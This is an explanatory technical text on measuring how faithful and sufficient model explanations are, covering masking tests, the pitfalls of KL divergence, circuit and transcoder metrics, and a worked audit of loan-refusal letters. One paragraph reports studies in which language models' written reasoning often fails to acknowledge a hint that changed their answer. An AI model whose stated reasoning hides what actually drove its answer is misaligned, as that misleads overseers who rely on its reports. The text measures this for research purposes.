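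For each case, the researchers kept the highest-ranked item, replaced every other word with a mask token, and recorded whether the predicted class changed. They then added the next item and repeated the test, averaging the results over all the cut-offs. Because a pair of phrases contains more words than a single word, the researchers kept the same number of words for all three kinds of item. They made 12 comparisons in total, using two models, BERT-base and BART-base, and ranking the items by Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients.

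Pairs of phrases were the most sufficient in seven of the 12 comparisons, and single words in three. But on FEVER, neither pairs of words nor pairs of phrases reliably beat a random selection, while single words did. In the opposite test, which removes the top-ranked words, single words did best in seven comparisons and pairs of words in five. Sun suggests that phrases may help because they keep more readable context together.

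It is unclear whether higher or lower sufficiency scores are better. The printed formula gives 1 when the prediction is unchanged, which makes higher scores better, but according to the chart captions, lower is better. The appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes, which fits the captions. If the charts follow the formula instead, the ranking would reverse.

Averaging over cut-offs also hides which explanation sizes preserve the prediction. A score equivalent to 70% agreement could mean that 70% of the explanations pass at every size, or that every explanation fails at the smallest sizes and passes at the rest. Both models are small classifiers with three fixed labels. The study included no decoder-only models, the type behind today's chatbots, partly because of the computation required.

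A later chapter of the thesis tests five language models that generate answers. The researchers gave them passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, so each answer showed whether a model had used the passage or its training. The highlighted words often failed to identify which source the model had used, especially in long contexts. Widely used gradient-based highlights were of little use here, so a good faithfulness score on a classifier doesn't guarantee that a method will explain a generated answer well.

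### KL divergence on nearly certain answers

Language models often give one answer a probability close to 1, particularly after further training on a narrow task. KL divergence is then hard to interpret. If the model does this on x, the divergence from x to z is almost the same as the predicted-class loss. The score is therefore about twice as high when that answer's probability on z is 0.0001 as when it is 0.01, although the model would almost never give the original answer in either case.

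Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found KL unstable in this situation. They tested whether a model's chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is enough to produce that answer. They blocked the answer's direct access to the prompt and computed the KL divergence from the original answer probabilities to the new ones. The test resembles a check on a factual explanation that keeps the reasoning and hides the prompt. But the model has already processed the prompt while writing the reasoning, so information from the prompt can still reach the answer indirectly.

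On a model trained to repair faulty code, the divergence depended strongly on how uncertain the model was with the full prompt visible, and it did not rise or fall steadily with that uncertainty. Jia and colleagues concluded that the score partly reflects the model's certainty instead of its reliance on the prompt. They prefer a measure based on gradients:

$$\text{direct dependence}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{prompt}}g_t}{\sum_{t\in\text{all tokens}}g_t},$$

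where $g_t$ is the length of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the numbers that represent token $t$. If the gradients add up to 2 over the prompt, 7 over the reasoning and 1 over the answer, direct dependence is 0.20. Gradients of the loss tend to shrink as an answer becomes certain, but a share stays the same if they all shrink in proportion, which may be why this measure varied more smoothly.

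A validation test of the measures compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged how often the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, giving rates of 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, while a KL measure of whether the reasoning was necessary ranked the two models in the opposite order. A single comparison between two models is only modest evidence for the gradient measures.

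Gradient shares also can't replace a check on a factual explanation. They describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, whereas a factual explanation is supposed to preserve the answer when most of the input is removed. Computing them also requires the model's weights, and Jia and colleagues still recommend KL as a fallback for models that outsiders can only query. For nearly certain answers, total variation is another option, and label agreement is most stable because the margin is large.

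KL can also become infinite for purely numerical reasons, when software rounds a tiny probability to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and mainly uses differences in scores or probabilities instead of KL. When Yang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-1.5B in a 16-bit format, about 38% of its next-token probabilities became zero, and one of PyTorch's KL functions returned infinity for almost every token.

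Very similar outputs cause the opposite problem. Their divergence is a small number left over after larger terms cancel, so rounding errors can be larger than the divergence itself. Yang and colleagues compared the Qwen model with two copies compressed to 8 bits. PyTorch's other KL function understated the average divergence by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other. It returned negative values, which are impossible for a true KL divergence, for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. Replacing these with zero, as is usually advised, does not correct the errors in the positive values. Computing the divergence directly from the raw scores (logits) removed the errors. The problem mainly affects comparisons between very good explanations, since rounding hardly matters for a divergence of 0.5.

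### Keeping part of the model instead of part of the input

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, test a similar claim about parts of the model. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough to produce some behaviour. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. This circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

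To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original input but replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit with zeros, averages over many prompts, or signals recorded on another prompt. These replacements serve the same purpose as fill-ins for missing words or pixels, and an empty circuit corresponds to a blank explanation.

The analogy fails because testing a circuit changes the model and keeps the input the same. A factual explanation that passes shows how the deployed model treats another input, whereas a circuit that passes shows that a modified model, which nobody uses, gives the same output. A loan applicant therefore can't learn from a circuit what the bank would decide about a different application. Circuits also usually describe behaviour over many prompts rather than a single decision, and outsiders can't test them without access to the model's internals.

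Researchers compare the outputs using several measures. The table applies four of them to the "refuse" example. The first column of probabilities now represents the full model, and the second represents the circuit.

| Measure | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token match | the most probable token | fails |
| KL divergence | all the probabilities | 2.08 |
| Logit difference, "refuse" minus "approve" | two chosen tokens | 1.10 for both, a perfect match |
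| Recovered loss | the token that actually comes next | 27% |

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it has the same blind spot as a check restricted to label words. Recovered loss is

$$\frac{L_\varnothing-L_C}{L_\varnothing-L_N},$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy on the actual next token for the empty circuit ($\varnothing$), the circuit ($C$) and the full model ($N$). The 27% assumes that the next token is "refuse" and that the empty circuit gives it a probability of 0.01. Since the target is the real text and not the model's prediction, a circuit that corrects one of the model's mistakes can score above 100%.

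*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuits, rescales task performance in much the same way and calls the result faithfulness. It then computes two scores over a range of circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would have a CPR of 1.2, which is better than a perfect copy's 1, but a CMD of 0.2, which is worse than a perfect copy's 0.

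*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding the components that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour. CMD therefore fits factual explanations more closely. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying components that harm performance. Such methods add these components to the circuit early because their effects are large, and adding them lowers faithfulness.

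Geng and colleagues provide much more evidence than the two hypergraph papers on conflicts between label agreement and a loss. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods on four language tasks, checking which circuit had the lower KL divergence from the full model and which more often gave the full model's answer on a separate set of prompts. For Greater-Than, they used their looser rule. Depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence gave the full model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Some of these conflicts may come from using different prompts for the two checks.

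How often the worse circuit ranked higher under KL depended heavily on the replacement signals. In a second experiment, the researchers made circuits by editing known ones. On Greater-Than, the worse circuit ranked higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. In those zero-replacement reversals, the circuit that KL ranked higher scored on average 25.5 percentage points lower on answers. The answer check always used signals from other prompts, so here too the two checks were applied to differently altered models. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected reversals, 96 disappeared.

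Rounding errors also affect circuits, because researchers often score each connection by the KL divergence from removing it, and most of these divergences are small. In three tests on GPT-2 models, Yang and colleagues found that 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were negative or off by more than 10%. The 1,000 highest-scoring connections were still correct at the usual 32-bit precision, but with 16-bit numbers, only 38% of them were correct on GPT-2 medium.

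### Replacement models

Unlike a circuit, a replacement model substitutes new, more interpretable parts for some of the original ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaced a model's MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features of which only a few are active at a time. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

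They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial predictions. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures don't show which replacement is better. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which replaces only the final layer that scores tokens, found that the top token stayed the same more often when its lead in the original model was large.

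Matching the top token may also require much less of the model than matching the full distribution. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly from its early layers, can reproduce the high-probability end of the output distribution.

When replacing several layers at once, you also have to choose whether each new layer receives the original model's signals or signals that already contain errors from earlier replacements. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests both versions, as well as replacing one layer at a time, and notes that a perfect replacement would do about equally well in all three tests.

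Closely matching a model's internal activations doesn't guarantee that its output is preserved. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of the model's own neurons and trained a linear correction for their combined output. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLPs' outputs much less accurately.

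For individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local* replacement model. It keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed and adds back the transcoder's errors, so its output matches the original model's exactly. It therefore scores perfectly on both checks by construction, and these scores are no more informative than MACEM's 100% label agreement.

The researchers measure how much of the computation goes through the features and how much through the corrections. Their *replacement score* is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes only through features, and their *completeness score* gives partial credit. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for separate transcoders in each layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs scored 0.617 and 0.902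 on 100 prompts, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

None of these scores shows that the replacement works the same way as the original. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues made the same internal changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

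## Choosing a check, setting a threshold and reporting the result

The right check depends on what the explanation leads its reader to believe. An applicant may think it means that the decision would be the same, while the bank's staff may think the model would be just as sure or would respond in the same way. Each claim is false for a different set of the four cases A to D.

| What the reader is told | What to compute | Cases in which the claim is false |
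|---|---|---|
| The decision would be the same | label agreement, under the deployed decision rule | B |
| The model would be just as sure of it | absolute change in the predicted class's probability | A, C |
| The model would respond in the same way | distribution distance | A, C, D |

Plain cross-entropy doesn't fit the second claim, because it ignores how sure the model was about x. If the claim is only that the model would be *at least* as sure, case C satisfies it, and the tester can treat any rise in probability as no change, as Carton and colleagues do. To claim that the bank refused the applicant because of the features shown, the tester would also need removal tests.

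### Justifying the choice: credit refusals

Shanklin and colleagues give a more systematic way to choose. They break each of eight published faithfulness scores into three parts: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one and how to aggregate the results. They argue that the scores differ because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but a set of kept words isn't a definite claim about the model. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that the words are enough to produce it. They prove that scores for these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

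On this view, there is no single correct score, so the tester has to justify each of the three parts by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the rules says these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. Shapley values average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

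The credit setting helps to justify the choice of reference profile. A reference close to the approval line is favoured because a notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. The same reasons would favour using a barely approved applicant's values for the features that a factual explanation leaves out. The model would then approve if no features were kept, so any refusal would have to come from the kept features.

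How to treat factors that act together remains unresolved. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either, because it scores both factors as zero when either is enough to trigger a penalty.

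Label agreement can settle part of this example. Suppose the applicant differs from the reference only in these four factors, and her log-odds are 9.5 higher as a result. Keeping delinquency and inquiries while resetting the other two factors leaves her 5.5 above the reference. So does correcting utilisation alone, because that removes the whole joint effect. If the bank refuses anyone more than 5 above the reference, she is still refused in both cases, so the two listed reasons pass the check and correcting utilisation would not have got her the loan. If the cutoff is 6, she is approved in both cases, so the reasons fail the check and correcting utilisation would have been enough.

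Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and aggregation for future work, so their case doesn't settle whether to use label agreement or a loss. But the notice explains a decision, which is a good argument for label agreement.

### Blank and random references

A score means little until the tester knows what a useless explanation would score. Suppose a model predicts "approve" for 90% of applicants and also for a blank input. A blank explanation then has an agreement rate of 90%, so an explainer that reaches 92% adds very little. If the model instead predicts its two classes equally often, a blank explanation scores 50%, and 92% is a good result.

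*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* proposes a formula for this kind of comparison. The paper is about surrogates, simple models that imitate a complex one near a given input, but the formula works for any loss:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{L}{L_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $L$ is the average loss of the explanations and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a reference. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse. With zero-one loss and a blank reference, the explainer that reaches 92% has a skill of 0.20 in the first example and 0.84 in the second. The normalised sufficiency of Carton and colleagues is the same formula applied to a single case, with the drop in probability as the loss.

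An average skill can hide poor results where they matter most. The paper fitted surrogates around 50 points near a neural network's decision boundary and compared them with a constant prediction. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the points, where 4.3% of the test inputs lay. The paper reports the raw loss next to the skill, which is useful because a ratio doesn't show whether the losses are large or small.

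The tester has to define the blank input, because a model may respond differently to different versions of it. Carton and colleagues delete every word, while *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) uses a sequence of zeros to compute the normalised score. The tester also has to run the model on the blank input instead of guessing the result from the class frequencies. Carton and colleagues' model learned a strong bias towards "neutral" on e-SNLI, even though the three classes are equally common.

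A blank explanation shows what the model does with no information. Random explanations show whether any other features would have done as well, but they must be the same size as the real ones. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested ExIFFI, an explainer for anomaly detectors, by altering the features it ranked highest and comparing the effect with that of altering random ones. Altering the top feature had 23.8 times the effect of altering a random one, but with 20 features the ratio fell to 12.2, because a larger random set is more likely to include a feature that matters. Sun matched the random baseline to the average number of words across the dataset. Matching case by case is safer when explanations vary a lot in size.

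*MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) presents a graph network that produces its own explanations. For models that predict a number, where a raw score has no natural maximum, the paper subtracts the average score of 10 random explanations of the same size from the explanation's score. Its scores come from removing the explanation, but the same subtraction works when the tester keeps only the explanation. Every average should be reported with its spread. MEGAN had the best average in its group, at 1.10, but the standard deviation over 25 runs was 3.03.

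Dembinsky and colleagues list 15 publications that test whether explanations differ significantly from random or naive ones. Such a test is easy to pass, since with enough cases even a tiny advantage over random explanations becomes statistically significant.

### Where a threshold can come from

Few of the metrics in Dembinsky and colleagues' review have a clear threshold for a good explanation. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* likewise concludes that no universal threshold exists, because the acceptable error depends on the application and its consequences.

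Carton and colleagues' results show why it is risky to reuse a threshold chosen for another dataset or model. On the reading comprehension dataset MultiRC, rationales written by people had a sufficiency of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is best, and the model's accuracy rose when it saw only the rationales. On a set of film-review sentences, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. Sufficiency on FEVER also kept fluctuating during training after the model's accuracy had settled, so one version of a model may meet a threshold that the next version misses.

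A tester can start from the consequences of a false statement when setting a threshold for label agreement. A bank that sends 10,000 refusal letters a year and accepts a failure rate of 3% accepts about 300 false letters. For a loss, the tester can base the threshold on how large a change in the output must be to affect somebody. If the bank sets interest rates by bands of predicted risk, each 0.10 wide, a total variation above 0.10 in a two-class model always moves the applicant into another band. A smaller change sometimes does too, so the threshold should be no higher than 0.10.

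The tester also has to allow for chance, because a sample gives only an estimate of the true agreement rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates near 100%. If a share $p$ of $n$ cases agree, its limits are

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. (Here $z$ is a constant, not the explanation input.) The simpler textbook interval, $p\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, shrinks to nothing when every case agrees, as if 20 successes out of 20 proved that failures never happen.

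Showing that an agreement rate is above a threshold requires the lower limit of its confidence interval to be above that threshold. With 200 cases and a threshold of 95%, this means at least 197 agreements.

### An audit of 200 loan decisions

A hypothetical bank wants to send refused applicants a letter saying that the model would still refuse them on the basis of four features alone. Before seeing any results, it decides that at most 5% of these letters may be false, so the lower limit of the interval for label agreement among refusals must be at least 95%. An auditor draws 200 of last year's decisions at random. The model approved 150 of these applicants and refused 50, using a cut-off of 0.5. For each case, the auditor keeps the four features, sets the others to their medians or most common values, and runs the deployed model. The auditor repeats this with a blank explanation and with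 ten random sets of four features per case.

The explanations preserve the class in 194 of 200 cases, or 97%, with an interval from 93.6% to 98.6%.

| | All | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Agreements | 194 | 149 | 45 |
| Agreement rate | 97.0% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 93.6–98.6% | 96.3–99.9% | 78.6–95.7% |
| Agreement, blank | 75.0% | 100% | 0% |
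| Agreement, random | 76.5% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| Median total variation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Median total variation, blank | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

The letters go only to refused applicants, so the overall agreement rate of 97% is a poor measure of how well their explanations work. The rate for refusals is 90%, and its lower limit of 78.6% is far below the required 95%. Most of the agreements are on approvals, but these provide almost no evidence because the model approves a blank application too. A blank explanation even does slightly better on approvals than the real ones. On refusals, the real explanations do much better than either reference, so the four features contain most of the information needed to reproduce the model's refusals, though not enough to meet the bank's standard.

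The sample of 50 refusals was also too small to confirm a rate of 95%. Even if all 50 had passed, the lower limit would have been 92.9%. The bank needs at least 73 refusals if none fail, and more if any do.

The 95th percentile of total variation is 0.21, compared with 0.76 for the blank explanation. The output therefore moved by 0.21 or more in about ten cases, only one of which changed class. The others don't matter for the letters, but they would if the bank also used the explanations to justify an interest rate.

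The six failures fit in a short table.

| Failure | Decision on x | P(refuse) on x | P(refuse) on z | Margin of x | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | refuse | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 | refuse | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4 | refuse | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | refuse | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 6 | approve | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

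In five of the failures, the decision was close and the output barely changed. The letters for four of them would still be false, but a better explainer might not help much, and the bank could instead tell these applicants that the decision was close. Failure 5 is a real defect, because the model gave refusal a probability of 91% and the explanation left out most of the reason for it. The auditor restores the missing features one at a time and finds that the model refuses again when a recent default is restored, so the explainer should have included the default.

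The bank could also check every letter before sending it and rewrite the ones that fail. This would protect applicants, but the agreement rate of the letters it sends would be 100% by design, like MACEM's. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this concern about explainers that optimise the metric used to judge them, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. If the bank rewrites failing letters, it should report the share of refused applicants for whom it found no explanation that passed.

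### What to report

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a standard card for explanations in AI-based medical devices. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. One part of the card describes the method, its intended users and task, its limitations and known failures, and how the developers validated it. The other part gives scores for fidelity, consistency under small changes to the input, agreement with human explanations, and usefulness. A report on a factual explanation can follow the same pattern:

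- **Claim:** the exact words the reader will see, and the check that matches them.
- **Model:** its version, decision rule and cut-off.
- **Cases:** how the tester chose them, how many there are in each predicted class, and how many got no explanation.
- **Explanation input:** the fill-in, and the results with at least one other.
- **Formula:** the loss in full, with the order of its arguments and whether higher or lower is better.
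- **Independence:** whether the explainer's search already enforced or optimised the same check.
- **Results:** the agreement rate with its interval, and the median and 95th percentile of the loss, overall and by class.
- **References:** the same numbers for blank explanations and for random ones of equal size.
- **Threshold:** its value, the reason for it, and whether the tester set it before seeing the results.
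- **Failures:** both outputs and the margin of x for each one, or for a random sample if there are many.
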